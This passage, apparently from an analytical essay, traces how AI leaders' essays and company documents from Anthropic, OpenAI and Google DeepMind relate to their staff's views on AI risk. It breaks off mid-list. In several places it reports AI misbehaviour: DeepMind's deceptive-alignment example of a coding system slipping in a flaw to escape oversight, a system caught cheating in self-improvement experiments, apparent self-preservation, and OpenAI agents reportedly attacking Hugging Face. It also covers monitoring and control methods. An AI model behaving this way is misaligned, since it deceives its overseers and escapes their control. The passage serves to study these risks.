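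Another commenter, apparently also an employee, doubted that any AI company would ever have paused just because of a policy like the original. The commenter thought a company would pause only if it already believed pausing was a good idea. They said Anthropic might still reach that conclusion, and that "easily a dozen people" would quit and blow the whistle if it hid serious evidence of danger.

### Whether staff led or followed

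Karnofsky argued for the change inside Anthropic from February 2025, but version 2.2, which the company published that May, still opened by calling the RSP a public commitment. For a year, the person who would lead the rewrite disagreed with the published policy. The new policy and his post also share some wording, such as goals that are "ambitious" but "achievable" and that act as a "forcing function". Shared wording would usually suggest that an employee had picked up the company's language, but the company was more likely using Karnofsky's, because he held his view before the policy changed.

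Kaplan may also have anticipated the text's "zone of ambiguity", though not by that name. One of thezvi's readers summarised an earlier conversation among Anthropic's leaders in which Kaplan said that setting thresholds had been surprisingly hard, and that there was a big range in which nobody could tell whether a model was safe.

Hubinger followed the text more closely. He defended the commitment to pause while Anthropic had one and defended relying on transparency once it didn't, though he gave his own reason for the switch. Thomas came closest to resisting, because he regretted the loss of the old promise, but none of the employees in these discussions called for Anthropic to restore it. However, these were only the employees willing to argue in public, and Karnofsky wrote that staff had debated internally whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old threat of delay.

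None of them ruled out stopping either. In September of that year, Amodei called for capabilities to advance more slowly. Karnofsky wrote that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances. He said he had described those circumstances in a private document, which he might later turn into a public piece.

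## Essays by chief executives Dario Amodei and Sam Altman

Dario Amodei publishes essays on his personal website, and Sam Altman on his personal blog. Both write in the first person, so the essays are formally their own opinions, while Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's Charter are company statements. But both men also speak for their companies in these essays. Altman wrote on his blog in 2025 that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". Amodei went further in September 2026, announcing in an essay about pacing AI that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

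The following month Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company was keeping the promise about evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The company's lawyers and investors now had to take account of a commitment Amodei had made on the company's behalf on his own website.

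The essay and the prospectus also differ on AI self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". thezvi reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's name is on both documents, so an employee who wanted to know the company's position would have to decide which to believe.

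*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei's reputation among the risks that the company disclosed. If his public standing can hurt the share price, his essays matter to investors too.

### From a good future to five dangers

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei set out to correct the impression that he was a "doomer". He wrote that he focused on risks because they were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally good future. Readers who accept this view of risks as obstacles will look for ways to remove them, and are less likely to ask whether companies should be building the technology at all.

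Amodei covered health, mental health, poverty, government and work, and made his most detailed case about biology. He argued that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a lack of talent is the main limit on the number of discoveries. He said a few scientists make them repeatedly, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

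Amodei guessed that AI systems working as researchers could speed up discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He was very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year, because cells take time to grow and scientists have to repeat experiments.

Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which divides them into five: AI that acts against its developers' intentions, people who use AI to destroy, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. The audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions. The narrator spends about 23 minutes on the economy, 19 on destruction, 19 on seizing power and 4 on indirect effects. The sections on destruction, power and the economy include passages headed "Defenses", so readers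 read about a remedy soon after each of these dangers.

The list in Amodei's essay sorts dangers by who or what does the damage. Anthropic's 2023 scenarios sorted possible futures by how hard safety turns out to be, and Evan Hubinger still used that scheme in November 2025. This difference helps trace employees' statements to their source. For example, an Anthropic employee who describes alignment as harder than building a steam engine is using the older scheme, whether or not she agrees with Amodei's essay.

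The prospectus is much closer to the essay. Judging by Nolan's account and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it covers at least four of Amodei's five dangers.

| Danger in Amodei's essay | Matching warning in the prospectus |
|---|---|
| AI that acts against its developers' intentions | Systems may "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
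| People who use AI to destroy | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| People who use AI to seize power | Authoritarian governments could build high-tech surveillance states |
| Economic disruption | Disruption greater than that from earlier technologies, and concentrated wealth |

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's prospectus both list misuse, misalignment and disruption, but this is weak evidence that the company took its list from the essay. These are obvious categories for anyone dividing up the subject, and Anthropic had named all three in 2023. Because Amodei runs Anthropic, the match is also almost no evidence of what ordinary employees think.

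Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public, but thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning extinction only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as a routine problem. They disagree partly because Nolan is comparing the filing with other companies' filings, while thezvi is comparing it with how dangerous he thinks AI is. The risk section is at least unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or about 28 percent. The filing from SpaceX, an AI rival, has 38 out of more than 250.

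### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, so in *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He listed the abilities he had in mind and summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase is vivid and unusual, which makes it a good candidate for tracing in what employees say.

Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses" differently in the two essays. In 2024 he used it mainly to explain what AI could do for science, and to argue that AI would not transform the world in seconds or days, because even a country of geniuses would have to wait for hardware and experiments. In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine that a literal country of this kind appeared somewhere in about 2027, with 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. He had first described the geniuses as medical researchers and now treated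 them more like a new foreign power, so someone who borrows the phrase may be expressing either hope or alarm.

Outsiders have used Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" to disagree with him. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he was 90 percent confident that such a "country" would exist within ten years. Patel replied that AI coding tools did not seem to have produced a flood of new software, and wondered whether this should lower expectations of the "country of geniuses". *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a review of the interview, disputes Amodei's claim that everyone would know if the geniuses had arrived. The reviewer thought a company might "get the geniuses" and hide the fact, or that the geniuses might be capable and misaligned enough to hide it themselves.

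Neither Patel nor his reviewer was speaking for Anthropic, and both used the phrase because their readers would recognise it. Using it shows only that a writer has come across Amodei's wording, which by 2026 a person could pick up from a podcast without having read either essay. The same sentences from an employee would still look like good evidence of Amodei's influence.

There is little evidence about Anthropic's own staff. Uses of the phrase by Amodei and by outsiders can't show whether his colleagues took it from the 2024 essay or were using it at work before he published it. Finding out would require colleagues' public statements from before and after October 2024, and preferably some of the company's internal messages.

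### "Race to the top"

Amodei's other well-known phrase, "race to the top," is much harder to trace to him because it is older than Anthropic. The Obama administration gave that name to a competition for education grants in 2009, and people had long used "race to the bottom" for competition that lowers standards. An AI researcher could have combined the two ideas independently of Amodei.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. Suppose one company lets outsiders inspect its models, and customers and job applicants like this. Its rivals then let inspectors in too, and the first company needs a new practice to stay ahead, so standards rise again. Amodei wrote that he, his co-founders and Anthropic's employees had shared this aim since the company began,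 so the idea may have started with any of them.

The company had published part of the argument in 2023, when it suggested that safety research would spread if it also made models more valuable to customers. But the race spreads only profitable safety practices. Filters that make a product more trustworthy may win customers, but a year-long pause to improve security would probably lose them, and rivals would have little reason to copy it.

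Jared Kaplan's and Holden Karnofsky's arguments for dropping the promise to pause fit this limit. Neither was commenting on the phrase, and both could believe that competition improves some practices. But they expected competition to discourage pausing, which is the most expensive practice.

Amodei had reached a similar view by September 2026. He still wanted a race to the top, but he also asked governments to require the evaluators and to help companies coordinate. He would need governments less if rivals reliably copied good practices. An employee who used the phrase "race to the top" in 2023 may therefore have meant a quite different plan from one who used it after that essay.

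### What Amodei tells his staff

Employees also hear Amodei's views directly. He told Patel that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, in a talk staff call the "Dario Vision Quest", and that a large fraction of the company attends in person or by video. He works from a three- or four-page document covering three or four topics, which may include new models, products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions.

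Amodei also writes a great deal in a channel on the company's Slack. When Patel mentioned reports that he wrote many memos for staff, Amodei said he would call them comments, not essays, and that they often addressed questions from employees or worries raised in internal surveys.

An hour-long talk every two weeks adds up to about 26 hours a year, while the audio version of *The Adolescence of Technology* takes about two. An employee who attends most of Amodei's talks will have heard far more of his reasoning at work than the essay contains, and may have heard some of the essay's arguments before it was published. If she later repeats one of them, the published essay may not be the reason.

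Employees can also influence what Amodei writes. He wrote the January essay over his winter break, after years of answering their questions. If an engineer asked in November how Anthropic would stop a government from misusing its models, and Amodei worked out his answer in Slack, that exchange might have shaped a passage in the essay. Outsiders would see that the two agreed but not who had influenced whom.

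Amodei said he wants this agreement. He thinks he and the other leaders have to explain Anthropic's strategy, values and mission, and that the company is stronger when "everyone is on the same page about the mission" while still debating how to accomplish it. This is unusually direct evidence that a chief executive tries to shape how his staff think, but he is hardly a neutral judge of whether he succeeds. He also said that Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, so some of the agreement may exist before new employees hear their first talk.

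Amodei estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on making sure the company's culture is good. This rough estimate covers much more than explaining risk, including whether people like working there and whether teams cooperate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, rounds it up to almost half, and the headline calls culture "the only thing that will win the AI race". Amodei told Patel, more modestly, that with 2,500 employees he could no longer follow every detail, and that culture was one area where his effort had a large effect.

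Amodei also told Patel that he can be "entirely unfiltered" with employees, whereas public statements often need a defensive style. If so, his essays are more cautious than what he says at work, and some employee statements that look like dissent may be closer to his private view than to his published one. Outsiders can't check this without recordings of the talks. His openness also doesn't guarantee that employees will speak openly. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares his approach with the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, and notes that some critics think such a culture can make employees more guarded.

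Anthropic has also grown very quickly. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi reports. If Amodei's figure of 2,500 was right in February, more than half of the staff had joined in the seven months since, after he published both essays. These employees could have read the essays before they applied, and some may have applied because they liked them. This makes it especially hard to tell whether the essays shaped their views or attracted people who already held them.

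### Altman's "gentle" singularity

Altman (2025) declared in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June that "the takeoff has started". The singularity is the point at which AI improves so fast that the future becomes very hard to predict. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising the term in a 2005 book, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman still expected a huge transformation, but said that it would not feel like one and that people would find it "impressive but manageable".

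Altman gave two reasons. The first is that people get used to what AI can do. They are amazed when it writes a beautiful paragraph, but soon wonder when it will write a novel. The second is mathematical. Exponential progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve.

If some measure of AI's ability doubles every year, the past always looks flat and the future steep, so a steep view ahead is not a sign that this moment is special. Suppose the measure now stands at 1,024. It was 32 five years ago and will be 32,768 five years from now. Someone five years ago, looking back at 1 and ahead to 1,024, saw a curve of exactly the same shape and got through the rise that followed.

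This describes the curve correctly but leaves out how the change affects people. The measure rose by 992 in the last five years and will rise by 31,744 in the next five, while a court or a school may still need two years to change its rules. Whether the change stays manageable depends on whether society's ability to adapt grows too. Altman asserted that people can adapt to almost anything, and pointed to how they found new work after the industrial revolution.

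Altman also wrote in the essay that AI might allow a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month, which would be 120 times the normal speed. He called current progress a "larval version" of AI that improves itself. A decade of discoveries in a month would probably not seem gentle or "bit by bit" to anyone who had to respond to them.

Altman proposed two steps to address risk. Developers should first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term. His example of failure was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own interests. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear. But he didn't repeat his 2023 suggestion that developers might need to slow down together,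 or discuss what to do if alignment remained unsolved when the technology was ready.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Kahn (2025) thought Altman might be right that the takeoff had begun, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether it would be gentle. He also discussed an experiment with AI that rewrites its own code, in which the researchers had caught the system cheating. They said the cheating was easy to detect in that case but that preventing it needed more work.

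### Whether OpenAI's researchers agreed

When Altman described a gradual singularity in June 2025, the idea of gradual change had been circulating at OpenAI for more than two years. He was repeating his own 2023 post, Boaz Barak's January post and the company's March statement on safety. Barak can't have taken his view from Altman's essay, because he published his post five months earlier.

The later statement that best matches Altman's essay is Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI had not arrived in one obvious moment. Brockman and the essay make the same argument, but he might have said this even if Altman had never written the essay.

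His comment that safety was almost becoming a bottleneck qualifies Altman's optimism without contradicting it. Even gradual change can outpace the people responsible for it, as OpenAI found when it had to pause the long-running model.

Altman himself made the clearest qualification to the essay in June 2026, a year after publishing it, when he and Jakub Pachocki argued that an international body should be able to slow frontier development. But he still spoke about AI in grand terms. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, Fortune reported him as saying that he was looking beyond superintelligence and thinking, for the first time in over a decade, about "what is the next thing".

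It is much less certain how OpenAI's researchers reacted to the essay when it appeared. Barak wrote too early to be reacting to it, and Brockman is a co-founder whose views probably developed alongside Altman's, so neither is good evidence of whether the essay persuaded staff. Employees' use of Altman's vocabulary isn't good evidence either, because "singularity" and "takeoff" were common among people who discuss AI long before he used them. The claim that change will be gradual isn't unique to OpenAI. Amodei told Patel that he expected AI to spread through the economy extremely fast but not instantly, since companies need time to adopt it. A researcher who says something similar could be agreeing with either chief executive.

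### Disagreement at the two companies

Amodei has a more distinctive vocabulary than Altman and has described in far more detail how he speaks to his staff. This makes his influence easier to look for, but doesn't show that it is greater. Altman also speaks to OpenAI's employees, including at the September 2026 company meeting where he reportedly raised the possibility of pacing. If he had told an interviewer how often he speaks to them and what he says, the two companies might look much more alike.

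Anthropic's current employees seem more willing than OpenAI's to disagree in public, as Karnofsky and Drake Thomas did over the scaling policy. At OpenAI, the sharpest public criticism has come from former employees, such as Miles Brundage and Todor Markov. But the disagreement at Anthropic was about a policy, not Amodei's essays. Several Anthropic employees also write regularly on forums where people expect to argue about AI risk, and they may be more or less loyal than colleagues who never post there.

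The most serious disagreement at Anthropic became public in September 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes a researcher who quit, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Nolan quotes a passage from the prospectus acknowledging that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists even "within our organization".

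Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, which is compatible with the colleague's number. The colleague may not have gotten that number from Amodei, since Zac Hatfield-Dodds was already writing in January 2023 that 10 percent seemed too low for a related danger. Amodei thinks the danger is grave and that a careful company should respond by helping to build the technology. The researcher who quit had worked at such a company and agreed that the danger was grave, but blamed the companies for taking the risk.

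## Google DeepMind's 2025 approach, written by its own safety researchers

Google DeepMind's staff wrote its main strategy text, whereas Amodei and Altman wrote essays that their staff could then agree or disagree with. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* came out on 2 April 2025 with 30 authors, most of them safety researchers. Rohin Shah, the first author, and his colleagues presented it as Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from AGI. Shah would therefore be repeating his own work if he later divided up the dangers of AI in the same way.

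Colleagues who had no part in the paper, or who joined the company later, could still use it as a template for talking about AI risk, and it could give its own authors a common vocabulary. Some years earlier, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* listed eight team members' views separately in tables, so readers could see where they disagreed. The thirty authors of the 2025 paper wrote as "we", so outsiders can't tell which of them would have put a point differently.

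### Five working assumptions

The authors made five assumptions about how AI will develop. The summary at the front of the paper lists only the last four.

1. Companies will keep building AI in the current way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The authors therefore designed safety methods for this kind of system, and they wrote that they would have to rethink the plan if a new kind replaced it.
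2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. People alone will struggle to supervise systems that outperform them, so AI has to help.
3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. The authors wanted an "anytime" plan, meaning one that a company could put in place quickly.
4. Progress could speed up sharply once AI does the research that produces better AI. Safety researchers would then have little time to react, and might have to hand more of their own work to AI.
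5. Progress will be roughly continuous. Ability won't jump a long way unless the computing power and research effort behind it jump too.

The fifth assumption limits how much AI improves at each step, but not how quickly the steps come. Suppose ten equal increases in computing power once took ten years and now take ten months. Each model would still be only a little better than the last, so researchers could test their methods at every step, but they would have a month instead of a year to learn from each one.

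OpenAI had also described AI progress as gradual in March 2025, and used the idea to defend releasing models. DeepMind's researchers used it mainly to justify postponing work on some problems, including most of those specific to superintelligence, because they expected some warning before those problems arose. If progress isn't gradual, the problems could arise before anyone has worked on them.

### Who or what is at fault

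The authors sorted risks by their cause, because they thought each cause needed a different kind of remedy.

| Area | Who or what is at fault | Example | What the authors did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user who wants to do harm | A hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure | Main focus |
| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | A system gives answers that it knows are wrong, and the people checking them are convinced | Main focus |
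| Mistakes | A complicated world, and a system that doesn't know it will cause harm | An AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | Set aside |
| Structural risks | No single person, organisation or system | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions until people lose control | Set aside |

The researchers warned that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself outside the company.

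"Knowingly" here covers any harmful output whose reason lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put that reason into words. A model that turns down loan applicants because of their ethnic group is therefore misaligned, while a model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral, has made a mistake. Researchers can in principle detect the first problem by examining the model, but they would have to know about the funeral to detect the second.

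The authors set mistakes aside because they expected ordinary safety engineering to work when no adversary is looking for weak points. They thought a mistake was unlikely to harm humanity by itself, except mainly in military uses and in research where an AI system invents something dangerous without realising it. The research exception is large because faster scientific discovery is among the main benefits they hope for from AGI, so AI systems doing original research would be common if the technology succeeds.

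Google DeepMind's safety researchers set structural risks aside because each one needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a single company can't create. That is reasonable in a technical paper, but it excludes most of the dangers that come from how AI companies behave toward each other. Racing is one of the excluded dangers, although the researchers acknowledged that one developer's restraint may achieve little if another races ahead.

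Entman worried about omissions that readers don't notice. The omission of governance here is hard to miss, because the researchers wrote that it is "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Still, an employee could easily get used to discussing only misuse and misalignment and forget the warning about governance.

### The technical plan

To prevent misuse, developers first test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, they watch for suspicious users, restrict some abilities to vetted users, protect the model from theft and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, puts this approach into practice. Testers also try to break the safeguards. They get extra help, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may try harder than they can.

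Google DeepMind's safety researchers did not expect refusal training to be enough, because users can write prompts that get around it. Image-recognition systems have a similar weakness, which is still largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

The plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to pursue the right goals, which requires telling its good answers from its bad ones. This is difficult when the model is more capable than the people judging it. The plan's main solution is "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge AI. One version is debate, which Anthropic had also discussed in 2023. If one copy of a model hides a subtle flaw in its answer, another copy can gain by pointing it out to the human judge.

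Early evidence for these debates was mixed. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described experiments in which AI models both debated and judged. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge that information. When the debaters had no extra information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team thought the arguments were fairly good and the judges were the problem.

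A reader of the 2025 paper objected online that the method assumes honest debaters. A co-author replied that the aim is to design a game that honest debaters win, but conceded that the mathematical proofs often show only that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one, and that a model in training may not find the strategy the proofs predict.

For the second line of defence, developers assume that training has failed and treat the model as they would an employee they don't trust, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

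The authors called this combination "defense in depth", the common engineering phrase that Barak and OpenAI had also used earlier that year.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of the material on misalignment was at least two years old. In March 2023 members of DeepMind's alignment team shared slides about their strategy, with a note that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them. They expected the greatest danger to come from two failures in training:

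- Specification gaming, in which the developer rewards the wrong thing and the system exploits the error.
- Goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

In 2025, DeepMind's safety researchers used the same two failures, together with the growing ability of AI systems, to explain the danger that concerned them most, "deceptive alignment", in which a system pursues a long-term goal of its own, hides it and deliberately takes power from people. Their example is a system that writes software and earns a reward whenever the company uses its code. It learns the goal of getting its code used, whether or not the code is good. Once the developers trust it and check it less, it slips in a flaw that lets it add code without their oversight.

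Google DeepMind's safety researchers thought developers would very probably reward some wrong behaviour. They were much less sure that this would produce a harmful long-term goal, which they rated "very unlikely to plausible".

The definition of misalignment also seems to have come from the team. In 2023 its members hoped that the worst outcomes would come from cases where an AI system "knows" it is doing something people don't want, since researchers could then concentrate on those cases. Google DeepMind's 2025 definition includes this knowledge. The idea moved from staff slides into a company document, though Shah worked on both.

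Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structural risk as a category in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents left out some dangers, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. Allan Dafoe later joined DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 paper, which cites the article.

In that older scheme, according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, "accident risks" meant any AI system behaving in unintended ways. The term therefore covered both a system that deceives people and one that is merely confused. The 2025 approach splits the category in two, placing deceit under misalignment and confusion under mistakes. "Mistakes" is the newest of the four areas, since neither the 2023 slides nor the 2024 summary had treated it separately.

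In the 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues also admitted that their main projects did not necessarily "add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and wrote that they were revising the whole approach. They listed gaps that the paper later covered, including monitoring and training for unfamiliar situations. A team member who talked about those gaps in late 2024 would have been making the paper's points months before it came out.

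### "Mistakes" in the paper and "accidents" on the blog

DeepMind announced the paper on its website the same day in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which listed the four areas as "misuse, misalignment, accidents, and structural risks". All four people who signed the post had also written the paper, so the change to "accidents" is not evidence that the company overruled its researchers. Someone probably thought the word would be more familiar to general readers.

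But specialists knew the word "accidents" in another sense. In the older scheme, accidents included misalignment, so a reader who knew that scheme might think the post had listed the same danger twice.

The two words also suggest different things about who is to blame. In an online discussion about two years earlier, Shah had written that calling a product failure an "accident" sounded to him like blaming somebody, as people blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. By that reasoning, "accident" would lead readers to question the company, while "mistake" suggests that the AI system got something wrong. There is no evidence that the authors chose either word for this reason.

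The post's definition of misalignment is also narrower. It covers systems that pursue a goal different from the one people intended, such as a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to get seats that are already taken. The biased loan model easily fits the paper's definition, but it may not fit the post's, because it needn't be pursuing any goal.

The post and the paper differ more on how cautious to be. In the post, Dragan and her co-authors wrote that even a small possibility of harm "must be taken seriously and prevented". In the paper, they and their colleagues recommended that developers handle most risks by releasing technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. They reserved the stricter approach for severe harm, and wanted developers to weigh costs and benefits carefully wherever safeguards would limit what AGI could do for people. An employee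 who repeated the post's sentence would be promising more caution than the researchers recommended in the paper.

### What the company's leaders said that spring

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed both texts. He went beyond them in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, saying that AGI "can and should be regulated". The paper makes no such demand and even cites airline deregulation as a case in which looser rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe, though that passage is about ordinary risks. Legg also told Axios that safety had become "a bad word" in some political circles but not, as far as he had seen, among researchers.

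Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is not one of the 30 authors. *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told NBC News in March 2025 that AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Legg's median forecast was 2028. "Plausible by 2030" is broad enough to fit both forecasts, which may be one reason the authors chose it. Hassabis gave his estimate before the paper came out, so he can't have taken it from there, and his view on timing is little evidence of whether he divides risks the way the paper does.

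Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sounded least like the researchers. "The biggest risk could be missing out," he said at an AI summit in Paris earlier that year, as Axios reported. The researchers shared some of this concern, writing that society would need significant evidence before giving up AGI's benefits. But most of their 145-page paper was about how to prevent severe harm. Google's employees could therefore get very different accounts of the main danger from their chief executive and their safety team.

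### How the paper has fared inside Google

More than a year later, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who co-wrote the paper, called it the best place to read their team's "overarching vision". They said the paper and a later plan for controlling AI systems had been very useful for organising their work. So, by their account, the paper does serve as a template for what the team does.

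The 2025 paper has had less obvious influence on how Google DeepMind's safety researchers talk about risk. Shah and Sebastian Farquhar discuss misuse and misalignment as risk areas, but not mistakes or structural risks. The team already used the terms "misuse" and "misalignment" in 2024, so their continued use isn't evidence of the paper's influence. Shah and Farquhar also describe the team as working on "existential risk", as they did in 2024, although the paper's central term is the broader "severe harm".

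Shah and Farquhar come closer to echoing the paper when they describe "model forensics", in which researchers investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether an AI system had bad intentions. In one case a system seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the researchers concluded that its instructions had been ambiguous. This is roughly the paper's distinction between misalignment and mistakes, so it could count as an example of shared categories. But anyone investigating a strange incident would want to know whether it was deliberate.

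The team has also changed its mind about methods. In 2024 it was putting a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. After mostly negative results, the interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, another of the paper's authors, shifted most of its effort to other work. His team still wants to use models' internals to make them safer, so it was disagreeing with an earlier choice of method rather than with the four areas.

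Another change brought the team closer to the paper's position. Its researchers used to avoid working on Google's current Gemini models because these seemed a poor guide to future dangers. They now think that progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over to the models that will speed up AI research. The paper had already favoured methods that fit current systems, in case powerful AI came soon. This is a fairly strong example of the paper and the researchers sharing an argument, because the researchers changed what they worked on as well as what they wrote.

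Other Google employees can also take their vocabulary from the Frontier Safety Framework, which now involves many teams across the company. The framework sorts dangers partly by subject. A recent version added "harmful manipulation", for example. The paper's four risk areas were deliberately not based on subject, so an engineer who talks about manipulation or cyberattacks is probably following the framework. If an engineer who had no part in the paper divided risks into all four areas, that would be much better evidence that the paper's vocabulary had spread.

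### Rivals and critics

DeepMind's researchers called their plan most similar to Anthropic's 2023 "Core Views", but with significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They wrote that OpenAI focused on automating alignment research, which DeepMind's researchers saw as a way to speed up the work, not as its main aim.

Nolan called these remarks "subtle jabs" and wrote that the researchers accused OpenAI of focusing too much on alignment research. His summary is harsher than what they wrote and omits the word "automating". The team had already noted in its 2023 slides that using AI for alignment research was a major part of OpenAI's plan and a less prominent part of DeepMind's.

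The researchers also openly borrowed categories from Anthropic, a competitor. To explain that nobody knows how hard misalignment will be to solve, they cited Anthropic's range from optimistic to pessimistic scenarios, and they concluded that developers should make cautious assumptions. Researchers can evidently adopt a set of categories without their employer promoting it.

Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 407* that he found "nothing too surprising" in the paper. He said DeepMind was tackling the problem much as the other leading companies were, by layering imperfect techniques. He praised its honesty about misalignment and was puzzled that the public paid so little attention. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run people over, and calling this a long-term research challenge.

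Judging by his wording, Clark had probably read DeepMind's blog and the paper's summary. He used the blog's word "accidents" and listed the summary's four assumptions without the fifth. If he had worked at DeepMind, these details would have looked like good evidence that the company had shaped his language, but he was describing a rival's work to his readers.

Outside critics were less satisfied. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that the DeepMind team had made an admirable effort but that much more was needed, because companies were far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI was too loosely defined for anyone to evaluate scientifically. A Google spokesperson replied that the approach could work with more than one definition of AGI.

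A commenter on a forum for alignment researchers liked the plan, but admitted to not having read most of it. The commenter thought safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended less on good plans than on whether their leaders would accept "moderately costly" measures. The paper can't settle this, because it describes what a developer should do, not what Google had agreed to do. In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues had accepted that the Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments, and argued that what mattered was whether the work got done.

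Shah and Farquhar report that Google now uses their team's research to detect misuse of its products, and that it monitors AI agents working inside the company. They describe the misuse detection as a complex change that affected many parts of Google's systems, so someone in charge must have accepted at least some cost. They don't mention any measures that the leadership rejected as too expensive.

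## The 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the essay that followed

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote a strategy for their own company, whereas "Pacing the Frontier," published in July 2026, was a joint letter from employees of several rival companies. About six weeks later, Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. Company leaders were already writing about slowing down in June, before the letter appeared.

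### What the companies had already written

OpenAI published Altman and Pachocki's June note, *Built for broad benefit*, seven weeks before the letter. They wanted an international organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. They thought this coordination was important because commercial and national pressures to compete are hard to escape.

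In the same note, they listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They also expected automated AI research to determine how fast the whole field moves. So OpenAI was building a technology whose development it thought the world might need to slow. They justified this by saying that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it.

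Altman had already written in 2023 that developers might have to slow down together. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and also called on the major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

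At least one employee, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, had written on the subject before the July letter. His comment on the letter is a link to his essay on restraining AI development, dated 19 March 2026. The idea of slowing down was therefore circulating among both staff and leaders before anyone signed the letter.

### What the signers asked for

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made a short argument:

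1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
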